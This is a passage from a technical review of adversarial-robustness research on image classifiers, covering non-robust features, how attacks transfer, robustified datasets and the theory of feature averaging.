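*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reported such a test in 2023. It covered supervised learning, which uses labels, and three methods that don't. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise.

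For the non-robust training set, they changed each randomly chosen image by at most 0.5 in L2 norm so that a standard supervised network's internal representation of it came close to that of a different image. They then gave the changed image the other image's label. They trained a network on these images, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs using the labels. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same learning method achieved on ordinary images, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

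On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.791 on a training set of robust features and 0.433 on the non-robust one. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gap was wider:

| Learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The paper gives 0.134 as the lowest non-robust score on Tiny ImageNet, but it also reports a lower score of 0.074 for contrastive learning. The gap is large with either number.

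The researchers also ran the experiment in the other direction, building non-robust CIFAR-10 images from networks trained without labels. Starting from random noise, they got the following accuracies, where chance is 10%:

| Network used to build the images | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked-image learner | Diffusion learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
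| Masked-image | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

In each row, the best learner was the one trained by the same method as the source. A contrastive learner did almost as well, though, on the images built from a masked-image network.

Attacks followed the same pattern. Adversarial examples built on one supervised network often fooled supervised networks with other designs, but rarely fooled networks trained by other methods, even when the design was the same. Part of this difference came from the details of the attack. In one test, accuracy was 78.51% without an attack and 70.31% after an attack on the full contrastive objective. A simpler attack that pushed an image's representation away from its original value reduced accuracy to 33.20%, and a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%.

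*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. It compares them to backdoor patterns, meaningless marks added to training images so that a network links them to a class. The results support the view that a feature's usefulness depends on the learner. They are also consistent with contamination, because networks trained by different methods may form different mixtures.

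But a signal can predict the label without helping to fill in patches or remove noise. The three methods without labels did not directly reward keeping a faint mark that identifies a class, and the linear classifier could use only what the frozen network had kept. Those methods would also tend to represent the content of the starting image, which remained visible. A low score therefore shows that the learner did not keep the signal in a usable form, but the signal may still be present in ordinary images.

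*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* changed the task instead. In 2024, the researchers trained small detectors to tell drones from everything else, including kinds of objects absent from training. Each detector combined a frozen image network pretrained on ImageNet with a small trainable classifier. The training set had 328 drone images and 328 images of birds, bald eagles and airliners.

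They gave every image a random label, "drone" or "not drone", attacked it towards that label, and trained a new detector on the results. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector ranks drones above other objects. With an L∞ budget of 0.25, the new detectors achieved the following:

| Frozen image network | Relabelled adversarial test images (chance 0.500) | Original test images (chance 0.035) |
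|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-small | 0.996 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.496 | 0.039 |
| ResNet18 | 0.998 | 0.042 |

The researchers took the near-perfect scores to mean that two of the networks had useful non-robust features, and the chance-level score to mean that EfficientNetB0 did not. Model size did not explain the difference, since EfficientNetB0 was the middle one in size.

All three detectors did little better than chance on the original test images, which are the better guide to usefulness in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The high scores on relabelled images show that a new detector could recognise the changes the attack made. If the attack marks every image it pushes towards "drone" in a similar way, a detector can learn to recognise that mark without learning anything about drones.

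EfficientNetB0 may also have failed because its training did not work. At a budget of 0.5, its average precision on the original images equalled the chance value to three decimal places for every type of object, with no variation across three runs. A detector that gives every image the same score would produce this result.

This experiment is unusually relevant to whether learners can separate ingredients because its networks were frozen. The new classifier could only combine existing outputs, so it could not relearn the image features. If those outputs contained mixtures that helped on ordinary images, we might expect the new detectors to do well on those images too, as the mixture-only learner does in the two-coordinate example, but they did not. The result is still weak evidence about either contamination or ordinary adversarial examples, because the training set was tiny and the attack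 budget was 0.25, about 16 times the common budget of 4/255. Attacks of that size may push the frozen network's outputs far outside their normal range.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), networks trained from scratch on attacks with a budget of 4/255 scored well above chance on original test images. The researchers searched 32 combinations of training settings for each dataset. When they doubled the budget to 8/255, the accuracy of the networks trained on non-robust features rose slightly on some datasets and fell by more on others, but stayed well above chance.

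They also checked whether the features remained useful on test images altered with blur, noise, contrast changes and compression. The networks trained only on non-robust features fell to slightly above chance on four of the five datasets, and stayed well above it only on chest X-rays for pneumonia. Networks with ordinary training also lost much of their accuracy. On altered tissue slides they averaged 24.89% balanced accuracy, compared with 45.78% for adversarially trained networks. On altered retinal scans the figures were 27.72% and 60.90%.

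On unaltered retinal scans, the order was reversed, with ordinary training at 82.90% and adversarial training at 72.60%. The signals that ordinary networks use therefore seem to help on images from the same source and fail when the images are altered. These results don't show whether the fragile ingredients are useful, because blur or noise could do harm either by erasing a faint signal that predicts the label or by disturbing a useless ingredient enough to spoil a mixture.

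Both networks in each of these biomedical experiments used the same convolutional design, WRN-16-8, and learned from labels in a similar way. If this design and training tend to produce particular mixtures, both networks could have formed them. Using a different design for the second network would make it less likely that shared mixtures came from a quirk of one design, but both networks could still form mixtures that arise from supervised training in general.

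## Attacks that teach nothing, and data reduced to robust features

Contamination can explain the success of the flipped-label experiment only if separate networks form similar mixtures. But each network may also have fragile components that other networks don't share. An attack that changes only those components should leave nothing for another network to learn, and Nakkiran built such an attack.

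A second test uses training data in which only robust features should predict the label. If a network can build fragile features from robust ones, standard training on such data should still produce a fragile network. Ilyas and colleagues made such a dataset, called the robustified dataset (D_R). Networks trained on it were much less robust than the adversarially trained network used to make it.

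### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran thinks of each PGD step as the sum of two parts. One part moves the image towards real images of the target class. If the target is "plane", this part may make a picture of a dog bluer, because planes usually appear against a blue background. The other part moves the image in a direction in which real images do not vary.

To isolate the second part, he trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, which differed from the attacked network f only in their random starting weights. He then changed each image step by step to lower

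$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

where t is the target class, y the true class and fᵢ one of the ten extra networks. The first term falls as f moves towards the target. The second falls as the other ten become surer of the true class.

Suppose the attacked network computes the contaminated feature x₁ + 3x₂ from the earlier examples, while half the other networks compute x₁ + 3x₂ and half compute x₁ − 3x₂, so that their average is x₁. With a linear loss, the two terms' effects on x₁ cancel, and the attack moves only the useless x₂. At an L2 budget of 0.5, it makes x₁ + 3x₂ wrong on 83% of inputs, close to the 87% for the strongest attack. A linear discriminant trained on the attacked inputs with flipped labels then gets only 35% of clean inputs right. If all the networks relied on the same fragile signal with the same weight, the two terms would cancel completely and the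 attack could not move the input.

On real networks, the attack nearly always worked. Nakkiran used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 2.5, which is five times the L2 budget of Ilyas and colleagues. He checked how often each attack also made a freshly trained network predict the target class:

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
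| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

For comparison, a network with 95% accuracy assigns an unaltered image to any given wrong class about 0.6% of the time. The L∞ attack therefore had almost no effect on new networks, even though none of them had been used to build it.

Nakkiran then repeated the flipped-label experiment with both kinds of attack. He tested the new networks on ordinary images, once with the true labels and once with every label moved to the next class:

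| Attack used to build the data | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on his images scored far below the 10% accuracy expected by chance. They had learned to label a visible cat as a deer, and had learned nothing from the attack's changes that helped on ordinary images. Crawford and colleagues later reran the experiment with a ResNet-50 and got 7.8% with flipped labels and 11.3% with random ones. With ordinary attacks, the same design had given 33.4% and 62.0%.

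Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result in their reply. They already accepted that bugs exist, and argued that fixing them would not remove the adversarial examples that come from useful features. They also saw the failure to transfer as support for their account. Nakkiran's dataset fell on the trend line when they added it to their earlier comparison of five network designs.

In the reply, they also argued, less convincingly, that if PGD leaked only a little useful signal into the images, the new networks should still rely mostly on the robust features, which indicate the original class. In their own experiment, predictions matched the true class more often than the shifted label (43.7% against 16.2%). But in Nakkiran's L∞ run with ordinary PGD, they matched the shifted label more often (40.4% against 23.7%). The 23.7% for the true class is still more than twice chance, so the attack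 did carry useful signals. The kind of feature a network mostly relies on evidently depends on the attack and the training. Nakkiran used a smaller network and 10 attack steps instead of 100.

He also pointed out that the original experiment implies a way to sabotage training. Someone who adds invisible changes to every training image, while leaving the correct labels in place, can make the resulting classifier systematically wrong. The 43.7% result means, by the symmetry of the labels, that such a classifier would label cats as birds and dogs as deer about 44% of the time.

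### Adversarial squares

Attacks of this kind do not require a fragile pattern in the data. Nakkiran showed this with artificial images the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, in which every pixel is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus random noise of up to 0.1. A tenth of the images have the wrong label. A classifier that uses overall brightness resists any L∞ attack smaller than 0.9.

He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these "adversarial squares" until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image, although the noise in the images is about five times as large on average. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

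A wrongly labelled bright image differs from a correctly labelled one only in its pixel noise. To fit both, the network must use the noise, which does not help it classify new images. If the trained network still classifies most unaltered images correctly, its output is a useful non-robust feature by the 2019 definition, and it mixes a robust signal with something fragile and useless. Ordinary training therefore seems to have produced something close to Goh's contaminated feature, but only because of the wrong labels and long training. Engstrom and colleagues observed that without label noise or overfitting, standard networks do not become vulnerable on this data.

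### How often ordinary attacks find such defects

Nakkiran's attack shows that isolated defects exist, but he had to look for them deliberately. Crawford and colleagues measured how often an ordinary attack ends up at one. They used the ensemble of four other networks described earlier, whose average output is f̃. For an image x of class y and its attacked version x_adv with target t, they calculated

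$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for clean images of class y and clean images of class t. Dividing by ρ corrects for very confident ensembles, which give large distances between any two classes. A value of 1 means the attack changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing the image with a real image of the target class would. A value near 0 means the attack exploited something peculiar to one network.

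The measure rests on the assumption that networks trained the same way from different starting points learn the same predictive features. Earlier studies found that such networks, particularly convolutional ones, learn similar boundaries between classes.

Crawford and colleagues checked the measure against the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they used in training. Networks learn to ignore such changes, so a real signal for the target class should survive them. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, images from ordinary PGD kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images from attacks like Nakkiran's kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct class.

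The share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10 depended heavily on the budget and on how the network had been trained:

| L∞ budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

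The percentages for adversarial training look high, but far fewer attacks succeeded against that network. At a budget of 5/255, the adversarially trained network classified 78.8% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the standard network. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the share for a standard network also fell as the budget grew, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

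The 0.2% at 8/255 reflects where PGD ends up when the budget is large enough to reach signals that other networks share, not the proportion of images with a defect nearby. Crawford and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks favour such signals. Any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the defects that weak attacks find are still there, and Nakkiran's attack found one for 98.6% of images at 8/255.

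Their results on sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights at which small changes hardly raise the loss, suggest that the two weaknesses can be separated. In their example plots, the loss around an isolated defect forms a narrow pit, while the loss around an attack on shared features is as smooth as around an ordinary image. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the defects and raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%.

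Sharpness-aware training did not make the shared features harder to change. The smallest L2 change that altered them averaged 0.38 with both standard and sharpness-aware training, but 1.61 with adversarial training. An earlier study found that sharpness-aware training improves robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy. We would expect this if the method removes useless ingredients, because removing x₂ from the contaminated feature makes it slightly more accurate.

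All of this fits contamination, but it does not show that the defects belong to useful features. A network could compute x₁ and x₂ in separate units and combine them as x₁ + 3x₂ in its final layer. It would give the same answers as a network with a single unit for x₁ + 3x₂, and Nakkiran's attack would work equally well on both, but in the first network the defect would be a separate, useless feature. The narrow pits are also some evidence against the simplest form of contamination, a linear mixture such as x₁ + 3x₂. Such a mixture has no pits, because once an attacker has pushed x₂ far enough to change the answer, pushing it further only makes the wrong answer more certain.

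### Building data from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues built D_R with the rebuilding method that Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon later used on test images. Let g(x) be the list of numbers that an adversarially trained network C computes from an image x in its second-to-last layer. For each training image x, gradient descent changes another, randomly chosen training image to minimize

$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

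The process ran for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, with no limit on how much the image could change except that pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. C's representation of the resulting image x_r is similar to its representation of x. Ilyas and colleagues gave each x_r the label of its x, trained a new network on these images in the standard way, and tested it on ordinary images.

Their aim was a dataset in which

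$$\mathbb{E}_{D_R}[y f(x)] = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{D}[y f(x)] & \text{if } f \in F_C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where D is the original data and F_C is the set of features that C uses, here the numbers in g(x). Ilyas and colleagues had no access to the features outside F_C, so they assumed that gradient descent on g leaves them as they were in the randomly chosen starting image.

If every function counts as a feature, the condition contradicts itself. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are both in F_C and D_R preserves their correlations with the label. The correlation of f₁ − f₂ with the label is the difference between those two correlations, so D_R preserves it too. But f₁ − f₂ may lie outside F_C, where the condition requires the correlation to be zero. As shown earlier, the difference between two robust features can be a useful non-robust one. A dataset that keeps several robust features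 therefore also keeps any non-robust signals that a learner can obtain by subtracting them.

The earlier subtraction example makes this concrete. It has x₁ = y + 0.5n and a faint, useful x₂ = 0.1y + 0.05z, with an L2 budget of 0.2. Suppose first that the robust network's only feature is x₁ + x₂. Gradient descent then moves both coordinates of the starting input by equal amounts until their sum is right. It leaves x₁ − x₂ at its starting value, which is unrelated to the new label. If the robust network has both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the rebuilt input matches the original in every respect. A linear discriminant trained on each dataset gives these results:

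| Features of the robust network | What the new learner computes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 98.6% | 94.8% |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ + 20x₂ | 99.8% | 49.4% |

In the first case, the method works even though its assumption fails. Gradient descent's moves give x₂ a correlation of 0.69 with the new label instead of the required zero, but the learner gains nothing from x₂ that the sum doesn't already provide. In the second case, the learner is fragile although both features are robust. Real representations are closer to the second case, since the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, though they may not all carry separate information.

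### How robust the new networks are

Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with L2 attacks:

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, D_R started from other images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, D_R started from random noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |

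Changing only the data raised accuracy under attack at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control was a dataset built in the same way from a standard network. Training on it gave 87.7% accuracy on clean images and less than 1% under attack, so the rebuilding process does not by itself produce robustness. Engstrom and colleagues treat D_R as a counterexample to any claim that a particular part of standard training, such as the network design or the training algorithm, produces fragile networks regardless of the data.

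Even so, much of the source network's robustness is missing. At the larger budget, the new network falls 49 points short of adversarial training.

Later work cast doubt on whether the remaining robustness was real. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four network designs on the public version of D_R and attacked them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which use no gradients. At an L2 budget of about 0.5, a small convolutional network scored 63.7% under PGD and 0.5% under AutoAttack. The best of the four, VGG11, fell from 47.5% to 6.9%. The networks had become so confident about the images they classified correctly that the gradient of the loss almost vanished, so PGD had little gradient to use. The researchers also devised their own method of optimizing a dataset for robustness, and networks trained on its output failed in the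 same way.

Ilyas and colleagues had partly guarded against this by running up to 2,500 steps of PGD and an attack with a different loss function. Accuracy never dropped by more than two points. The disagreement seems to come largely from the training. Tsilivis and colleagues did not use random flips and crops, and trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 2,000 passes through the data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* varied the data augmentation while holding the other settings fixed. Without augmentation, a network trained on D_R kept 8.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. Flips and crops raised this to 19.5%, and adding colour changes raised it to 20.8%. The last two figures are close to the 21.9% in the original paper, so a network trained on D_R with augmentation does seem to classify about a fifth of the test images correctly under strong attacks at this budget.

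Crawford and colleagues found a larger gap under L∞ attacks. Their network trained on D_R scored 84.5% on clean images, 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. The adversarially trained network scored 87.8%, 83.2% and 61.6% on the same tests. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.7, so it is a much harder test than an L2 budget of 0.5. On SVHN at 8/255, the network trained on D_R scored 12.7% and the adversarially trained network scored 63.2%.

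### Why so much robustness disappears

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* takes the shortfall as a sign that robust features are not enough. It argues that some vulnerability comes from the model and can be addressed only by a measure such as adversarial training. It also tests D_R with learning methods that do not use labels. On data built from an L∞-robust network, the lowest score among its four methods was 0.23% at 4/255, and supervised learning scored 3.52%.

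Crawford and colleagues first considered a similar idea, that training on D_R removes fragile features but leaves a network open to isolated defects. Their measure gave this idea little support at 8/255, where only 9.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10. Most attacks changed something that the other networks trained on D_R also used. At 3/255, however, 40.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, so defects may explain a good part of the gap under weak attacks.

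They concluded that non-robust features had come back. To check, they repeated the rebuilding process, using the network trained on D_R in place of the adversarially trained one. If this network had robust features, matching its representation of a horse should make the picture look like a horse. The rebuilt pictures instead looked like their starting images, as they do when the source is a standard network. An almost invisible change was enough to match the representation, which suggests the network's features are fragile. This is a judgement by eye, but it agrees with the attack results.

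Crawford and colleagues explain the return by saying that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, so no dataset can keep the robust features without the non-robust ones. They cite Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's experiment with small parts of recognisable patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose.

Their measure cannot show that these signals are left over from the original photographs. All five networks in the ensemble learned from data rebuilt with the same adversarially trained network. If the rebuilding added artefacts, all five could have learned them, and the measure would count them as features.

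Ilyas and colleagues offered a different account, based on overfitting and a shift in the data. They attacked the new network at an L2 budget of 0.25 on three sets of images:

| Test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| D_R images used in training | 77.3% |
| New images rebuilt in the same way | 62.5% |
| Ordinary test images | 48.3% |

About 15 points are lost between training images and new images of the same kind, which is overfitting. Another 14 are lost between rebuilt and ordinary images, which differ in ways not covered by the training data. A purely linear fragile feature would not produce this pattern. In the subtraction example, the classifier 2x₁ + 20x₂ is just as fragile on its training data as on new data.

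These figures do not account for the whole shortfall. They cover only the smaller budget, and the gap is larger at 0.5. There are no matching figures for the adversarially trained network, which presumably also does better on its own training images. A drop on ordinary images also doesn't show what the attacker exploits there, which could be a fragile signal that was weaker in the rebuilt images.

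Training on the version of D_R started from random noise gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the version started from photographs at a budget of 0.25, but 29.4% instead of 21.9% at 0.5. The photographs may supply detailed, irrelevant patterns that the network overfits. The comparison is imperfect, because the process ran for 10,000 steps from noise and 1,000 from photographs.

The remaining possibility is that the new network builds fragile features from the robust ones that D_R preserves. It could subtract them, as in the example, or gradient descent could average several robust patterns into one fragile feature. This explanation is hard to distinguish from that of Crawford and colleagues. In the subtraction example, x₁ + x₂ contains the fragile x₂, and a learner can also obtain x₂ by subtracting x₁ − x₂ from x₁ + x₂, so both explanations fit the same data. The explanations differ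 in substance only when a fragile signal cannot be recovered from the robust network's features and survives in D_R because gradient descent failed to remove it.

### An experiment that could separate them

One could test reassembly directly, without rebuilt images. One would take an adversarially trained network, freeze it up to its second-to-last layer, and keep only the units that stay correlated with the label under strong attacks at a chosen budget. One would then train two new linear classifiers on those units, using ordinary images and a standard loss. The first could only add the units, each with the sign that makes it useful for the given class, while the second could also subtract them.

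In the subtraction example, the first classifier would use only x₁ + x₂ and stay robust, while the second would be fragile. A similar gap in a real network would show that robust features are enough to build a fragile classifier. Leftover patterns could not explain the gap, because both classifiers take only the chosen units as input, and there would be no shift between rebuilt and ordinary images. The test would not show whether a network trained from scratch on D_R does the same thing in its earlier layers.

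A planted signal could test whether non-robust features remain in D_R. One would add to every training image a faint mark that identifies its class but is too weak to survive an attack, then train a network adversarially and build D_R as before. The mark may still predict the label in the rebuilt images. If a linear function of the robust network's units recovers it, the mark survived through a combination of the network's features. If no function of those units recovers it, linear or not, the mark survived because of how the images were rebuilt.

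Overfitting is the easiest explanation to test, because each training image can be rebuilt many times from different starting images. The extra data should shrink the 15-point gap between training images and new rebuilt images. Fragility that comes from subtraction should remain, because in the two-coordinate example the fragile weights are the most accurate no matter how much data the learner has.

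## How training averages robust patterns into a fragile feature

A learner can build a fragile feature by subtracting one robust feature from another. Gradient descent can also build one by adding many patterns inside a single unit, even when each pattern could support a robust feature of its own. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that this happens in a simple kind of data. Their result is consistent with the proof that adding robust features always gives a robust feature, because the outcome depends on whether the network applies a threshold to each pattern before adding them.

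### Two networks for the same clusters

Every input in their data is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of k clusters, where cluster j has centre μⱼ. To make an input, they choose a cluster at random and add standard normal noise to every coordinate of its centre. The centres have length √d and lie at right angles to one another. Some clusters are labelled +1 and the rest −1, in roughly similar numbers. For example, cats, dogs and frogs might be three clusters in a class called "animal". The learner sees the class label but not the cluster.

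One network that classifies such data has a separate detector for each cluster:

$$f_{\text{det}}(x) = \sum_{j \in J_+} \text{ReLU}\big(\mu_j \cdot x - \tfrac{d}{2}\big) - \sum_{j \in J_-} \text{ReLU}\big(\mu_j \cdot x - \tfrac{d}{2}\big)$$

J₊ and J₋ are the sets of clusters labelled +1 and −1. We call the product μⱼ·x the reading for centre j. It is about d for inputs from cluster j and about zero for all others. A detector outputs zero unless its reading exceeds d/2.

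Gradient descent arrives at a different network. Apart from a positive factor, it computes

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j \cdot x\Big)$$

In the averaging network, each unit responds to the average of all the centres in one class. Both this network and the network of detectors classify almost every clean input correctly. But Li and colleagues prove that the network of detectors withstands L2 attacks of size √d/3, while attacks of order √(d/k) make the averaging network misclassify nearly every input.

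Suppose there are k = 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and d = 10,000, so each centre has length 100. (These numbers and the calculations below are invented for illustration.) For a clean input, the reading is about 10,000 for its own centre and about zero for the other 99, give or take 100. With an L2 budget of 15, an attacker can subtract 1.5% of every centre in the correct class and add 1.5% of every centre in the wrong class.

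Each reading changes by only 150. The averaging network adds up 50 such changes for each class, so the total for the correct class falls from 10,000 to 2,500, the total for the wrong class rises from about zero to 7,500, and the network gives the wrong answer. It starts to fail at a budget of 10, which is √(d/k).

The same attack hardly affects the detectors, because a change of 150 cannot push the other readings past the threshold of 5,000. Using the whole budget against the input's own centre is more effective, but it lowers that reading only from 10,000 to 8,500. Bringing the reading below the threshold would take a budget of about 50.

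### Why the addition proof does not apply

The addition proof starts from features that are already robust, but in the example, the reading for a single centre is not a robust feature until it has a threshold. The table gives usefulness and robust usefulness at a budget of 15, after scaling. Readings for clusters labelled −1 count negatively, so a high reading always points to the cluster's own class.

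| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for one centre, no threshold | 0.10 | −1.40 |
| Reading for one centre, threshold at 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Sum of all 100 readings, no thresholds | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Sum of all 100 readings, each with a threshold | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Each cluster contains only 1% of inputs, so a reading helps on only that 1%, but without a threshold the attacker can change it by 1,500 on every input. With a threshold, the changes on the other 99% have no effect. The detectors are robust features, and so is their sum, as the addition proof requires. The proof does not cover the averaging network because the readings it adds are already fragile.

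The cone of robust linear features described earlier leads to the same conclusion. The average of label times input, E[yx], has length 10 here, which is less than the budget of 15, so the cone is empty and no linear feature is robust.

Applying a threshold after the addition does not make the averaging network robust. Li and colleagues prove that it fails under perturbations of order √(d/k) for any biases that keep it accurate on clean data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, explain why applying a threshold to each detector before adding works better. Only one detector is then active near a given input, so the network is sensitive to one centre. A network that adds first is sensitive to all k centres, and because they are at right angles, the combined sensitivity is √k times as large.

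The unthresholded sum is an ensemble feature in Goh's sense. But unlike in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness need not reduce accuracy here, because the weak signals come from the same patterns that the robust detectors use.

### How gradient descent arrives at the average

Frei and colleagues proved that trained networks are fragile on such data before anyone had proved what the networks learn. They studied two-layer ReLU networks of any width trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that once the average loss on n training examples falls below 1/n, the weights approach a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label.

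They showed that, with high probability, every such stationary point classifies new inputs correctly but fails under a perturbation of order √(d/k). The perturbation always points along Σyⱼμⱼ, where yⱼ is the label of cluster j, so the same direction works against nearly every input and every network that training could reach.

The labels fix the sign of every centre, but not the sign of a useless ingredient. Averaging therefore gives independently trained networks the same mixture. Contamination could explain the flipped-label result only if the networks shared a mixture in this way.

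Min and Vidal (2024) proposed in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that the trained network is the averaging network. They closely estimated the attack size at which it fails, which in the example is just above the budget of 10. They compared it with a network whose units raise their positive readings to a power p. A power of 3 suppresses small readings much as a threshold does, since 0.015³ is about three millionths. With p of at least 2 and one unit per cluster, such a network withstands attacks up to nearly √(d/2), or 71 in the example.

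They also explained why ordinary ReLU units might average. When training starts from very small weights, the units at first change direction without growing much. A unit with weight vector w that counts towards the positive class turns towards

$$\sum_{j:\ \mu_j \cdot w > 0} y_j\, \mu_j\; p \cos^{p-1}(\mu_j, w)$$

For an ordinary ReLU unit, p is 1 and the cosine drops out, so every positive centre that activates the unit contributes equally, however far it is from the unit's current direction. The unit therefore moves toward the class average. With p = 3, nearby centres contribute more and the unit tends to settle on one of them.

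Min and Vidal proved part of this, using a training set made up of the exact centres. An ordinary unit that gets close to the class average stays close during this early phase, while a unit with p of 3 or more that starts some distance away gets no closer. They left the final result of training as a conjecture, supported by simulations with ten clusters.

Li and colleagues proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU units in a slightly different setting, where the second layer's weights stay fixed. In their proof, every positive training input activates all the positive units after the first update. The network's scores for the correct labels also stay nearly equal across the training examples, so each example has about the same influence on the next step. The clusters are also about the same size, so every unit picks up nearly equal amounts of each centre in its class.

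The theorem needs strong assumptions. The dimension d must be at least of order k¹⁰, or ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants. The number of examples must be at least of order k⁷, and the starting weights and learning rate must be very small.

Simulations suggest that averaging also happens under milder conditions. Li and colleagues saw it with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, and still saw it with 50,000 examples. It also occurred when the cluster centres were not quite at right angles or differed in length. But they found that the starting weights and the learning rate had to be small.

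This limits what the theorem implies for image classifiers, which usually start with larger weights. The theorem of Frei and colleagues does not depend on the starting weights, but it describes the limit of very long training and does not identify the features the network has learned.

### Finer labels

If averaging happens because the training labels give only the class, training on cluster labels should help. Li and colleagues proved that it does in their setting. They trained a network to predict which of the k clusters an input came from, then summed the cluster probabilities within each class. Each unit aligned with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstood attacks of order √d.

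The robustness comes from gradient descent and the finer labels together, since cluster labels alone do not guarantee it. Li and colleagues constructed a k-class network that has almost no error on the cluster labels but still fails under perturbations of order √(d/k). Each of its outputs responds to one cluster centre plus the sum of all the centres in that class. The extra sum hardly affects clean predictions, because it raises the scores of all the clusters in the class by the same amount.

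Adversarial training also moved the units towards separate centres. In the simulation with ten clusters, where √d is about 55, training against attacks of size 40 produced the most robust network. Its units still separated less cleanly than those of a network trained with cluster labels, and it was slightly less robust.

Li and colleagues looked for averaging in real images by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a two-layer ReLU network of width 30, and trained only the new network. They defined the centre of each original class as the average of the ResNet's internal representations of that class. The units for each group aligned about equally with all five of its class centres when the network was trained on two labels, but training on the original ten labels produced units that aligned mainly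 with the centre of their own class.

The pretrained ResNet had probably learned from all ten labels, so it may have separated the clusters before the new layers averaged them. Li and colleagues partly addressed this concern by finding the same pattern with image representations from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. In both cases, though, they showed averaging among a network's internal representations, not among patterns of pixels.

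The robustness tests used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and one group of five classes from the other five on CIFAR-10. One network learned from two labels and the other from all ten. The ten-label network's two-class score was the sum of its scores for one group's five classes minus the sum for the other five. On both datasets, the ten-label network was more accurate under PGD attacks as the attack budget grew, with both L2 and L∞ budgets.

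The robustness gain agrees with the theory, but finer labels could help for other reasons, such as giving the network more information about each image. In Min and Vidal's experiments, a 500-unit network classifying digits as odd or even became more robust as the power p increased, and its clean accuracy rose slightly, but its units did not learn individual digits. Raising p also improved robustness on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the labels already separate the digits, so some of the gain must have a cause other than separating merged classes.

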